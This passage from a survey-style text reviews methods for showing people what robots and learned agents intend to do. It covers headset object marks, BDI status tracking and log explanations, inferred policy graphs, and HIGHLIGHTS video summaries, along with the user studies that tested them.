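These results come from a task where most of the difficulty was predicting the drone's next stop. The benefit would probably be smaller in work where the robot rarely gets in the way.

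### Marking an object

A path shows where a robot will go but not what it will do there. In *Projection-Aware Task Planning and Execution for Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, Chakraborti and Sreedharan instead use a headset to mark the objects a robot will handle. A green arrow over a block means that the robot will pick it up at some point in the plan.

In one example, a robot is about to spell BRAT with lettered blocks, but a person watching knows only that the word could be BRAT, BOAT or COAT. An arrow over the R would show that the word is BRAT, while an arrow over the T wouldn't help because all three words contain a T. The program checks when the robot's plan uses each block, then marks the one that the possible plans are least likely to use at the same step.

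If the person is working with the blocks too, the robot may need to mark something else. Suppose that the robot and the person each have to spell one of ART, RAT and COB, and the robot has chosen ART. The program looks for the block with the most overlap and puts a red cross on the A to show that it won't be available. The person can't tell from the cross whether the robot is spelling ART or RAT, since both use an A, but they can tell that COB is the only word left for them. In another demonstration, the person can claim a block by pinching its image in the air, and the robot makes a new plan without it.

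Each mark shows that an action will happen, but not when or in what order. If two plans use the same objects in a different order, the arrows may not show viewers which plan the agent will follow.

### Choosing a plan that is easier to show

In the examples so far, the robot already has a plan and the program only decides how to show it. Chakraborti and Sreedharan also describe a planner that takes the display into account when it chooses the plan. It adds the available marks to the robot's list of possible actions and looks for a plan with a low total of

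α × (cost of the actions) + β × (uncertainty about the plan)

The weights α and β set how much each part matters. The uncertainty is the entropy of the possible plans, which is 0 when only one plan is possible and 1 bit when two are equally likely.

Suppose a robot in a yard may start on a wall, a ramp or a drain. The wall and the ramp both need the pallet of bricks, and only the drain needs the pipe. If a display puts an arrow over whatever the robot will use next, a worker can recognize the drain job from an arrow over the pipe, but can't tell from an arrow over the bricks whether the robot will build the wall or the ramp.

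| Marked object | Cost | Uncertainty | Total with α = 1, β = 1 | Total with α = 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 6 | 1 bit | 7 | 9 |
| Pipe | 8 | 0 bits | 8 | 8 |

When clarity and the number of actions have equal weight, the robot takes the bricks, which leaves the worker unsure which of two jobs it is doing. When clarity has three times the weight, the robot takes the pipe and uses two extra actions to make its aim obvious. The choice changes at β = 2, where removing one bit of uncertainty counts as much as saving two actions.

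Working out the uncertainty properly at every step of the search would take too long, so the program counts how many possible goals have a simplified plan that uses the marked object. That count is 2 for the bricks and 1 for the pipe, which leads to the same choices in this example. Even with this shortcut, Chakraborti and Sreedharan had to limit each plan to two or three marks. The settings printed with their example also seem to be reversed, since the larger weight on cost goes with the longer word.

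Marking a finished plan takes the robot almost no effort, but poorly chosen marks can leave the plan ambiguous. Choosing a clearer plan changes the work, so this approach works only if the alternative plans are also acceptable. A foreman who needs a wall today won't want the robot to build a drain instead just because a drain is easier to announce, but the robot could still choose between different ways of building the wall.

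Sreedharan and colleagues similarly distinguish between behaving as people expect and changing what they expect through explanation, as model reconciliation does. A mark can also change what people expect. If the robot takes a detour because it can't reach a block, a red symbol on that block shows the person why. Chakraborti and Sreedharan demonstrate all of these uses with a headset, but they don't test whether people recognise the robot's aim sooner.

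### A cooking partner that shows its recipe

*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) studied people who shared a goal with an agent, whereas people in the drone study mostly had to keep out of the way. Participants played a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in one kitchen fetch onions and tomatoes, put them in a pot and serve the soup. Each participant controlled one cook, and a simple planning program controlled the other. All 60 participants saw the kitchen, and half also saw the recipe the program was working on and the actions it was about to take.

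Each person played 50 games of 50 seconds. Those who saw the partner's intentions trusted it more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). They also pressed fewer keys. The team's score did not differ significantly, although Le Guillou and colleagues had expected it to rise.

The two questionnaire results are not strong on their own, because the study compared the groups on four such scales and neither result would pass a standard correction for that many comparisons. However, trust rose again in a second experiment with new participants. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, by Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, reports that experiment and a third.

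| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the partner's intentions | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | | More trust, fewer key presses | No significant difference |
| 2 | 68 | People could pass items to the partner | More trust, and a larger share of actions spent passing items | Significantly lower |
| 3 | 100 | In half of the games, each team needed the person to contribute | A stronger feeling of responsibility in those games | No comparison given |

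In the second experiment, people who could see what their partner was trying to do helped it more and trusted it more, but unexpectedly scored lower. Berberian and colleagues think this was probably because the program was a poor cook. In the first experiment, scores were higher when people did more themselves and lower when they gave the partner more credit. People therefore seem to have done better by working around the partner, while the display made it easier to cooperate with it.

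A display of intentions can therefore encourage people to rely on an agent whether or not the agent deserves it. The recipe showed what the program would do next but not whether that was a good idea. The same extra cooperation might have raised the score with a more capable partner, but these experiments didn't include one.

The third experiment reflects better on people's judgement. Those who saw the agent's intentions felt more in control during successful games and less in control when the teamwork went badly, so their sense of control matched events better. The scores would also be useful to know, because the display was most likely to help in games where the person couldn't ignore the partner.

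### What the display costs in attention

Another possible cause of the lower score in the second cooking experiment is that players spent part of the 50-second game reading their partner's recipe instead of watching their own onions. Reading could also explain why players pressed fewer keys in the first experiment, although Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of efficiency because the number of useful actions, such as filling the pot, stayed about the same. The researchers also ask whether people could keep up with such displays in more complex work.

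Szafir reports a more direct measurement from a different task, in which 48 people flew a drone and photographed targets. One group watched the drone's camera feed on a tablet. Three other groups wore headsets, each with a different display: the feed above the drone, the feed at the edge of the wearer's view, or an outline of the area the camera could see. All three looked away from the drone less often and for less time than the tablet group. They also crashed less, averaging between 0.25 and 0.67 crashes, compared with 2.17 for the tablet group.

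This is good evidence against making people look back and forth between a robot and a screen, but it doesn't show that images in a headset take no attention. The researchers recorded when people could see the drone, so someone absorbed in the video floating above it would count as watching the drone. These people were also flying the drone, so they already had a reason to look at it, whereas a worker carrying planks has to look away from something else to see the robot.

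*A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) objects that earlier displays of intention assumed the user's full attention. Newer tests often make the same assumption. In *Mirror Skin* (2025), a robot shows on its surface that it is about to touch someone or that someone should touch it. Twelve people in virtual reality had to identify its intention as fast as they could, with no other task to do. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 people met a mobile robot that could signal a change of route. The experiment's hypotheses cover whether people understand and prefer such a robot, but not whether they can follow its signals while doing something else.

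NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that draws a robot's destination, route and safety zone over the camera view. After watching a series of scenes, 58 people correctly answered an average of 86.5% of questions about the robot's goal, the obstacles and the areas that would stay safe. More than 96% said the app improved their understanding. The account doesn't include a score for people without the app, so we can't tell how much the drawings helped. Users also have to hold the phone and spend most of their time looking at it, so it's a poor choice for someone carrying planks.

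Boateng, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Implicit Projection*, think explicit messages can interrupt people and disrupt the teamwork they are meant to support, because good teams coordinate without stopping to communicate. They propose using virtual shadows to give people the same awareness with fewer interruptions.

Of the studies with a headset or projector, the bead-stringing study comes closest to testing how much of people's time a display takes, because its participants had their own work to do. But the time they lost to interruptions doesn't include the time they spent looking at the images. The number of strings they finished would reflect both, and would show whether a display saves people more time than it takes.

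## Intentions read from an agent's program or inferred from its behaviour

The cooking partner could display its recipe because its program had stored one. Many learned agents store no such plan. They have a policy, which gives an action for every situation and may have no part that corresponds to "make onion soup". Video clips can show people what such an agent does, but a display that names the agent's goal must rely on inference from its behaviour. A label such as "delivering soup" looks the same on the screen whether a program read it from the agent's memory or inferred it from past runs, but the two methods are likely to produce different errors.

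### An intention as a stored object

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, beliefs are the facts the agent currently takes to be true, desires are what it should bring about, and intentions are the desires it is acting on. All three are data that another program can read. The programmer writes a library of plans in advance, each with an event that triggers it, a condition for using it and a list of steps. When the event occurs, the agent chooses a plan whose condition is true and starts on the steps, and this partly executed plan is the intention.

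A step can be a goal with plans of its own, so the library forms a goal-plan tree. Suppose a drone surveys a field while a colleague on the ground turns its pictures into a map. The event "survey the field" is at the top of the drone's tree and has one plan under it, with three steps: take off, photograph the field, and return to base. Taking off and returning are single actions, but photographing the field is a goal with two plans. If the sky is clear, the drone takes one picture from high up. If it is cloudy, the drone flies low over the field in 14 strips, and each strip is an action.

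This fork, unlike one in the shipbuilding robot's tree, marks two ways of achieving the same goal, and the drone needs only one of them.

### Status and progress

Someone working with a drone may want to know whether it has finished its task and, if not, how much is left. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of information to a BDI language called CAN. In the original language, an agent deletes an intention when it can take no further step, whether it succeeded or failed, so a display can't show which happened. The new version keeps a record of each request and marks it as pending, active, successful or failed.

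To estimate progress, a program lists every possible trace through the tree before the run and records its length. During the run, it divides the position of the latest step by the length of the trace. Events and plan choices count as steps, as well as actions. In the paper's example, an agent can respond to an event with a plan of two actions or a plan of three, so the traces have four and five steps. After the first action of the shorter plan, progress is 3/4, or 75%. If that action fails and the agent switches to the other plan, it is at step 2 of 5, and progress falls to 40%.

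That drop correctly shows that the agent has more work to do. But under the same count, the agent gets 50% for choosing the shorter plan, before taking any action.

A long branch that the agent never takes can distort the estimate more. The drone's trace has 7 steps in clear weather and 20 under cloud. Archibald and colleagues use the maximum length, so the estimate is based on the 20-step trace until the drone chooses how to photograph the field.

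| Latest step in clear weather | Position | Length used | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Start on the goal "photograph the field" | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Choose the single high picture | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Take the picture | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Return to base | 7 | 7 | 100% |

A colleague who sees 20% might reasonably start another job, although the picture is only two steps away. The figure then jumps to 71% even though the drone has only made a choice. A display could show a range instead, here from 4/20 to 4/7, or 20% to 57%. The range would still treat every step as equally long, so taking off would count as much as photographing the whole field. The method also excludes plans that call themselves, because their traces could be endless.

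The agent can alert its colleague too. A designer might write a rule that makes the drone send its position if it has parked itself after an engine fault, so that someone can collect it. Archibald and colleagues modelled a drone that fetches objects and checked by computer that it always marks a completed task as successful and a blocked one as failed. This shows that the labels match the state of the program, but finding out whether they help a colleague plan their own work would need a test with people.

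### From a log to an answer

A BDI agent's log can reveal more about the agent's reasons than a status can, because the log can record each change of belief and each choice of plan. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, turn the logs of agents written in the BDI language Jason into sentences. When someone asks about an event, their program picks out the earlier events that led to it. If an autonomous car turned left, for example, the answer might include a new belief about traffic on the main road.

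The design calls for three versions of each account. Developers would get the details of the Jason program, designers would get the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions without the technical details, and end users would get the functions they know from using the system. The prototype produces only the versions for developers and designers. The end-user version requires knowledge of the users' work that the log doesn't contain. The same obstacle arises with "MOVE l-1-0-5" in the shipbuilding plan.

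Even a readable account can be too long, and people who ask why an agent did something often have a particular alternative in mind. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), use that alternative to shorten the answer. One of their examples is a household robot that ordered beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. The program works in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that led to the order.
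2. It finds a plan that contains the expected action, fetching a beer. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan the robot used.
3. It lists the conditions that only the fetching plan requires. The important one is that there is beer in the fridge.
4. It searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false.

The answer is the moment at the fridge when the robot dropped its belief that there was beer inside. The owner learns which belief the robot relied on and when that belief changed, and can check the fridge.

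The answer is only as useful as the condition in the plan. In another example, someone asks why a vehicle turned left instead of right, and the program finds that the vehicle had dropped its choice of the right turn, which explains very little. The useful event, a report of heavy traffic, is further back in the log, and the program can trace it only if the log links each change to the plan behind it. The method also can't explain a choice between two plans that were both possible unless the log records how the agent chose. Davies and Esfandiari demonstrate the method on three small scenarios but don't test it with people.

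Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, explains an agent's choice between available plans by including its preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann wasn't in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The answer to why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two of those parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. In the basic version of the method, however, the program infers the preference from the choice, so even an explanation of a BDI agent can contain reasons that nobody stored. Saying that the agent used its own card because it prefers its own card adds nothing unless the programmer has also recorded what makes one option better.

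Winikoff tested the explanations with people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter answers, and that these increased their trust, their sense of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. A log that contains every reason is therefore a good source for a display, but it may be better not to show all of it.

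### Building a graph from behaviour

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) start from recordings of the behaviour of an agent whose program can't be read. They tested their method on pairs of agents playing Overcooked, with onion soup as the only dish, and recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 steps for each graph.

The analyst first chooses a few facts to describe each moment, such as what the agent is holding, whether the soup is ready and which move leads towards the serving counter. All moments with the same facts become one node. Each edge from one node to another is labelled with an action and the fraction of visits to the first node in which the agent took that action and reached the second. If the agent was in a node 200 times, and in 120 of those it moved right and reached a particular second node, the edge for that move is labelled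 0.6.

The analyst also names some possible desires. Each consists of a situation and an action that would fulfil the desire there. For "deliver soup", the agent must be holding soup and facing the serving counter, and the action is to put the soup down. The program works backwards from these situations and gives every node a rating, which is the chance that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. In a node where the agent can't fulfil it immediately, the rating is

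I(s) = Σ P(a, s′ | s) · I(s′)

where s is the node, a is an action, s′ is a possible next node, and the sum covers every edge leaving s.

Suppose the agent is holding soup and there are two possible next nodes. It reaches one with a probability of 0.6, and from there it delivers the soup 90% of the time. It reaches the other with a probability of 0.4, and from there it delivers the soup 20% of the time. The rating is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

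The program attributes an intention to the agent if the rating reaches a threshold that the analyst sets. With a threshold of 0.5, the display shows that the agent in this node intends to deliver soup, but with a threshold of 0.7 it shows no intention.

The program can also use the graph to explain the agent's actions. If moving right always leads to the node rated 0.9, the move raises the chance of delivery by 0.28, and the program gives delivery as the reason. To show how the agent might make the delivery, the program follows the best-rated next node at each step. This produces a single trace in which everything goes well, much like the shipbuilding robot's optimistic plan.

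*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained agent that is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup but has a rating of only 0.505 for delivery. The other cook is close to the dishes and may be about to serve the soup, in which case the agent often leaves the job to it. The display would name delivery as the intention if the threshold were 0.5, but would name nothing if it were 0.51.

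The display for use during a run is a line chart with one line per desire. Each line rises as the agent becomes more likely to fulfil that desire, and a vertical mark shows when the agent fulfils it. Most of the calculation happens before the run, so the chart can keep up with the game.

### How much behaviour the graph accounts for

With a low threshold, the program names an intention more often, but more of those intentions will go unfulfilled. An agent might, for example, spend 20% of its time in nodes rated 0.9, 30% in nodes rated 0.62 and 50% in nodes rated 0.2.

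| Threshold | Share of time with an attributed intention | Chance that the agent fulfils it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 47% |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the middle column interpretability and the last one reliability, and let the user choose the balance between them. Someone who wants to stay out of the agent's way may accept a few false alarms, while an auditor would probably set a high threshold and accept long gaps.

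The best published result is for an agent in a kitchen where a counter separated the two cooks. With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributed an intention to the agent 77% of the time, and those intentions had a 91% chance of being fulfilled. In a cramped kitchen where both cooks could reach everything, the program attributed an intention to the agents that specialised in delivering soup only 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

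The 91% is an average of the ratings in the graph, not a count from new games. It is correct only if the analysts' facts capture everything that affects what happens next. Analysts can check the graph by having a program play the game, choosing actions with the frequencies in the graph. For the agent with the 91% result, the program's score was within about 20 points of the agent's average of 395. For another agent in the same kitchen, the scores differed by 107.99 points, exactly that agent's average, so the program presumably scored nothing. When the analysts added the other cook's position to the facts, the difference fell to less than one point. Two graphs of the same agent can therefore differ greatly in how well they represent it, and a viewer couldn't tell from the line chart.

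### Commitment and chance of success

A rating of 0.62 doesn't show why the agent fails to deliver the soup in the other 38% of cases. Often, it may turn away to do something else, or the other cook may block its path. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the rating mixes how much the agent favours a desire with how feasible the desire is. Montese proposes comparing the rating with the highest one the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire.

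In the example, suppose 0.9 and 0.2 are the best ratings possible in the two next nodes. If the agent chooses between the nodes, it could reach 0.9 by always moving right, so with a rating of 0.62 it seems to have other priorities. If the other cook's movements decide which node comes next, 0.62 is the best the agent can do, and it is fully committed to delivery. A person working beside the agent would want to know which is true, because in the second case they could help by stepping aside.

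A stored intention doesn't fade when success becomes unlikely. If cloud keeps the survey drone waiting, its task stays marked as active, even though the chance of finishing may be close to zero. A policy graph would show the intention fading, although the drone's goal hasn't changed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found the reverse error in a graph of an agent that chose its actions at random. In a few nodes, random moves were very likely to fulfil a desire, so the program attributed an intention to an agent that had none. In the cramped kitchen, the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in these nodes, which was the clue that the desires didn't describe it.

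Reading a stored intention is also more direct, because the agent uses the same data to determine what it does next. The reasons a language model states don't determine its actions in this way and may not match its behaviour. But a stored intention's label is only the programmer's name for a plan. If a mistake in the program sends the drone to the wrong field, the display will still show "survey the field", whereas a graph of the drone's behaviour could show that it rarely reaches the right field.

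### Desires that nobody listed

A policy graph can reveal only aims that the analyst has listed. In the divided kitchen, one cook can't reach the pots or the serving counter, so it must pass onions and dishes to the other. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues had listed only desires to cook and to deliver soup, and their program found no intentions for this cook, although the pair couldn't score without its help. The researchers suggest adding a desire to put things on a counter.

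They discuss the objection and defend the use of outside suggestions. They argue that a program that searched the statistics for desires could pick up coincidences, and that the analyst would still have to work out why the agent would want each thing the program found. They illustrate the danger with an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow and picks another direction at random on red. Because green is rare, a graph that merges green with yellow scores better on a standard measure of uncertainty than one that keeps green separate. The merged graph hides the one action that earns a reward. If the analyst names "go up on green" as a desire, the fault becomes visible.

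The researchers also use the line chart to look for stretches with no attributed intention, where a desire may be missing. In one game, the chart was empty from about step 200 to 280. Both pots held soup, and the agent was waiting for a dish that its partner didn't pass. Later the agent stood next to the serving counter holding soup, but kept trying to interact with an onion on the dividing counter. The researchers think it had learned to keep that counter clear.

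This partly answers the objection, since gaps in the chart can prompt the analyst to think again, but it doesn't help when an unlisted aim produces the same behaviour as a listed one. If the researchers are right about the onion, the agent had an unlisted aim that showed in the chart only when it conflicted with delivering soup. Earlier in the game, an agent that cleared onions off the counter by putting them in a pot would have looked like one that wanted to cook. The four Ms. Pacman agents posed the same difficulty.

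The choice of facts limits what the analyst can ask. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. Their list of desires includes unsafe ones, such as ignoring pedestrians, so that an auditor can look for unwanted behaviour. But the recordings don't include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. A car that correctly drives through a green light therefore counts as failing to stop. The word "ignoring" is also stronger than the evidence, because a car that didn't detect a pedestrian could leave the same record as one that detected them and drove on.

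### Whether people can read the graphs

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say the line chart is easy to interpret at a glance, but they left studies with people outside the scope of their work. Montese's follow-up doesn't report any either.

The nearest evidence comes from a study of simpler policy graphs that don't attribute intentions to the agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used two kinds of display to answer questions about teams of learned agents. One showed the agents' graphs side by side, with each agent's most likely series of tasks highlighted. The other showed a table of which agent did which task and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. People did better with the table and rules on questions about how the agents coordinated. With the graphs, they had to compare one agent's graph with another's to find the connections.

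## Video clips of learned agents

People can watch an agent's behaviour instead of reading a graph of it. Video suits agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually changes its policy to earn more reward. Such an agent can play thousands of simulated runs, too many for anyone to watch, and most of what happens in them is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, mention a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. A program therefore has to pick out a few clips, and viewers will judge the whole policy by them.

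The clips show how the agent has acted in situations that may come up again, not what it will do next in a particular run. So they are most useful before a run, when someone is deciding whether to use an agent or which of several to use.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses a clip

HIGHLIGHTS relies on numbers that many learned agents already store. For each state (the situation at one moment) and each action, the agent has a Q-value, which is its estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The importance of a state s is the Q-value of its best action minus that of its worst:

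I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where a ranges over the available actions. A state is important if a wrong action there would cost a lot.

For example, a robot that can drive forward, left or right might learn to cross the yard by trial and error. At the fork, rubble blocks the way forward, and the right-hand way is longer than the left.

| State | Forward | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
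| On open ground | 60 | 58 | 57 | 60 − 57 = 3 |
| Beside a trench on the right | 55 | 54 | −40 | 55 − (−40) = 95 |
| At a fork | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

If there is room for only one clip, it will show the robot beside the trench. A viewer would learn very little from a single frame, so the clip includes what happened just before and after. In the original experiments, each clip was 40 states long and ended ten states after the important one.

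The program chooses clips while the agent plays and keeps a fixed number of them. When the agent reaches a state more important than the one in the least important clip, the program replaces that clip with a new one. It then ignores the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.

### Too many trenches

The robot passes the trench in every run, and each time the state scores about 95. A summary of the most important states would show the same manoeuvre over and over.

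Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, instead finds the clip in the collection most similar to the new state, and replaces that clip if the new state is more important. The table shows what both versions do at four moments when the collection has room for two clips.

| Moment | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS keeps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trench, run 1 | 93 | Trench (93) | Trench (93) |
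| Fork, run 1 | 30 | Trench (93), fork (30) | Trench (93), fork (30) |
| Trench, run 2 | 95 | Trench (93), trench (95) | Trench (95), fork (30) |
| Trench, run 3 | 94 | Trench (94), trench (95) | Trench (95), fork (30) |

In run 2, the basic version compares the new trench with the fork, because the fork has the lowest score, and discards the fork. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new trench with the earlier trench, so it keeps the fork.

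This rule makes variety likely but doesn't guarantee it. If two trench clips had filled the collection before the robot reached a fork, the program would have compared the fork with one of them, and the fork's score of 30 would have been too low to get it in. The designer also has to define similarity, for example as the distance between two lists of features. The shipbuilding display also needed a measure of similarity, but it used edit distance to compare whole runs, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares single states.

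### The original experiments

Amir and Amir tested the clips on three agents that played Ms. Pacman. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. People watched five-clip summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus if they picked the better player.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, summaries of random moments, and summaries of the first moments of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first moments, and 2.4 times as high as with random ones. The first moments misled people when they compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and viewers expected it to die soon.

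The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, the odds of a right answer were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Many people explained their choice by pointing out that the summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching it. On the two easier comparisons, the two versions did about equally well.

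HIGHLIGHTS has since become a standard comparison for newer methods. But the experiments tested whether people could tell a good player from a bad one, which they can do without knowing what either is trying to achieve. Amir and Amir suggest also testing whether people can predict an agent's actions. They also found, as did several of the other studies, that people's confidence didn't always match their accuracy. They suspect that viewers of a short summary think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

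### What importance misses

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of such sequences as giving an overview of a policy's strengths or weaknesses. Selecting moments by importance doesn't always provide that overview.

A highlights summary leaves out routine behaviour. The learned robot may spend nine-tenths of its time on open ground, where the score is 3, so a supervisor who watched only the highlights wouldn't find out how it normally drives. The clips also don't show how often the robot gets into the situations in them. Amir and Amir acknowledge that viewers may therefore give too much weight to single events.

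The agent's errors can also distort which moments the program selects. Suppose the robot has never fallen into the trench and wrongly gives the right turn a value of 53. The importance beside the trench is then 55 − 53 = 2, and the program will probably leave out the moment when the robot may drive into it. Poorly trained agents have the least accurate values, so the method works worst for the agents that most need checking. Amir and Amir suggest combining the values of several agents.

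The formula also gives a high score to any state with one terrible action, even if the agent would never choose it. A later study of Pacman, described below, subtracted the value of the second-best action from that of the best, because the game's controls include redundant moves that the agents ignore. In the yard, that formula gives 20 for the fork, 2 for the open ground and 1 for the trench, where the robot has two equally safe moves, so the trench drops from first place to last. The original formula is useful for finding states where the agent must avoid a disaster, and the Pacman formula for finding states where only one action will do.

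Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried other ways of choosing clips. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of logs. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The third had received such a large penalty for falling into the water that it never crossed the river. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who judged how far each player could get in the game and how much help it needed. The table shows how far people's relative judgements of the agents were from the agents' actual results, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch).

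| Moments in the clips | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Favourable and unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a bad moment to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only common moments were excellent at judging which agents would get far but poor at judging which needed help. Rare moments had the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two worked well for both judgements. Showing only unfavourable moments made all three agents look like failures. People who saw one clip of every kind judged badly and were the least confident, so more variety wasn't always better. A single continuous sequence worked surprisingly well, perhaps because it showed how the agent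 got out of trouble.

The study had no clips chosen by importance, so it can't show how HIGHLIGHTS would have compared. It suggests that the viewer's question should determine the choice of clips. Some failures were hard to diagnose from any of the clips. People tended to think the frog that feared water needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs.

### Adding a breakdown of the reward

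A clip of a car changing lanes doesn't show whether the car wants to go faster or just gets points for changing lanes. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added bar charts that answer this. They trained agents with a separate Q-value for each source of reward. The agent adds these up and takes the action with the highest total. A car might have these values:

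| Action | From changing lanes | From speed | From the right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Speed up | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The car moves left, and the bars show that most of the value comes from the lane change itself. The agent uses these numbers to decide, unlike the intentions in a policy graph. But the designer has to split the reward into meaningful parts before training, so the method can't explain an agent already trained in the usual way.

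Septon and colleagues ran one experiment with cars on a motorway, analysing answers from 127 people, and one with Pacman, analysing answers from 159. In each experiment, two groups saw states chosen by importance and two saw states chosen at random. In each pair of groups, one watched short videos and the other saw still pictures with bar charts. For each pair of rewards, such as those for speed and for driving in the right-hand lane, people said which one the agent favoured, or that it favoured neither.

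The bars helped in both experiments. Choosing important states instead of random ones helped only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars.

Combining bars with important states may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with bars and important states, compared with 44% with bars and random states, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. In Pacman, one agent valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills. Important states raised the share of people who recognised this from 12% to 30% without bars, and from 20% to 31% with them. But the question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

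As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the bars had an advantage in this test because the questions were about exactly what the bars display. Someone who wanted to know how a car behaves near a lorry would learn more from a video. Still, the result matters for displays of intention, because the questions were about what the agent was trying to achieve, and people answered them better with still pictures and numbers than with videos. They didn't seem to notice the difference, since those with bars were no more satisfied or confident than those with HIGHLIGHTS videos.

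The Pacman bars were also limited to the action the agent chose, so a viewer couldn't tell whether a tall bar had influenced the choice. If the agent expected the same high reward from pills in every direction, the pill bar would be tall, but pills wouldn't have affected the decision.

### Letting the viewer ask

In all these methods, a program chooses the clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets viewers describe the clips they want. It searches recorded traces without using the agent's Q-values, so errors in those values can't make it miss relevant clips.

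An expert first defines a list of simple facts, such as "in Lane 1" or "behind another car", and a program uses the recorded positions to work out which facts are true in each frame. The viewer then uses menus to describe the start of the clip, the end, and anything that must change or stay the same in between. For the motorway, the menus allow 30,000 queries.

Suppose a viewer wants to see how the car crosses from the top lane to the bottom one in traffic. They choose "Lane 1" and "behind" for the start and "Lane 4" for the end, and specify that "behind" stays constant. The program turns these choices into a formula:

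(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". The formula therefore describes a clip in which the car starts in Lane 1 behind another car and stays behind another car until it is in Lane 4. The notation is linear temporal logic, which engineers mainly use to check that a system meets its specification.

The program then looks for a match in the recordings, which might contain these frames:

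| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind another car | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The program reads forwards to frame 6, the first frame where a matching clip could end. It then reads backwards to frame 3, the first suitable start it finds. Frame 2 would also work, but the search stops before reaching it. The viewer sees frames 3 to 6, and the program continues from frame 7. In practice, clips have many more frames, and the system limits their length. A query takes less than two seconds, most of it spent preparing the formula.

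In this clip, "behind" is true whenever there is any car ahead in the same lane, so the car ahead may be a different one each time. Viewers can misread a query like this even when the program has answered it correctly, because they might expect the clip to show the car following one particular vehicle across the road.

The query also returns only successes. If the car sets off for Lane 4 and crashes in Lane 3, the recording doesn't match and the viewer never sees it. One participant in the user study added a destination to a query to see whether the car would fail to get there, and the experimenter had to explain that the system couldn't show this. To find failures, a viewer has to leave the end state out of the query. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the agent may never do what the query describes or may not have done it in the recordings.

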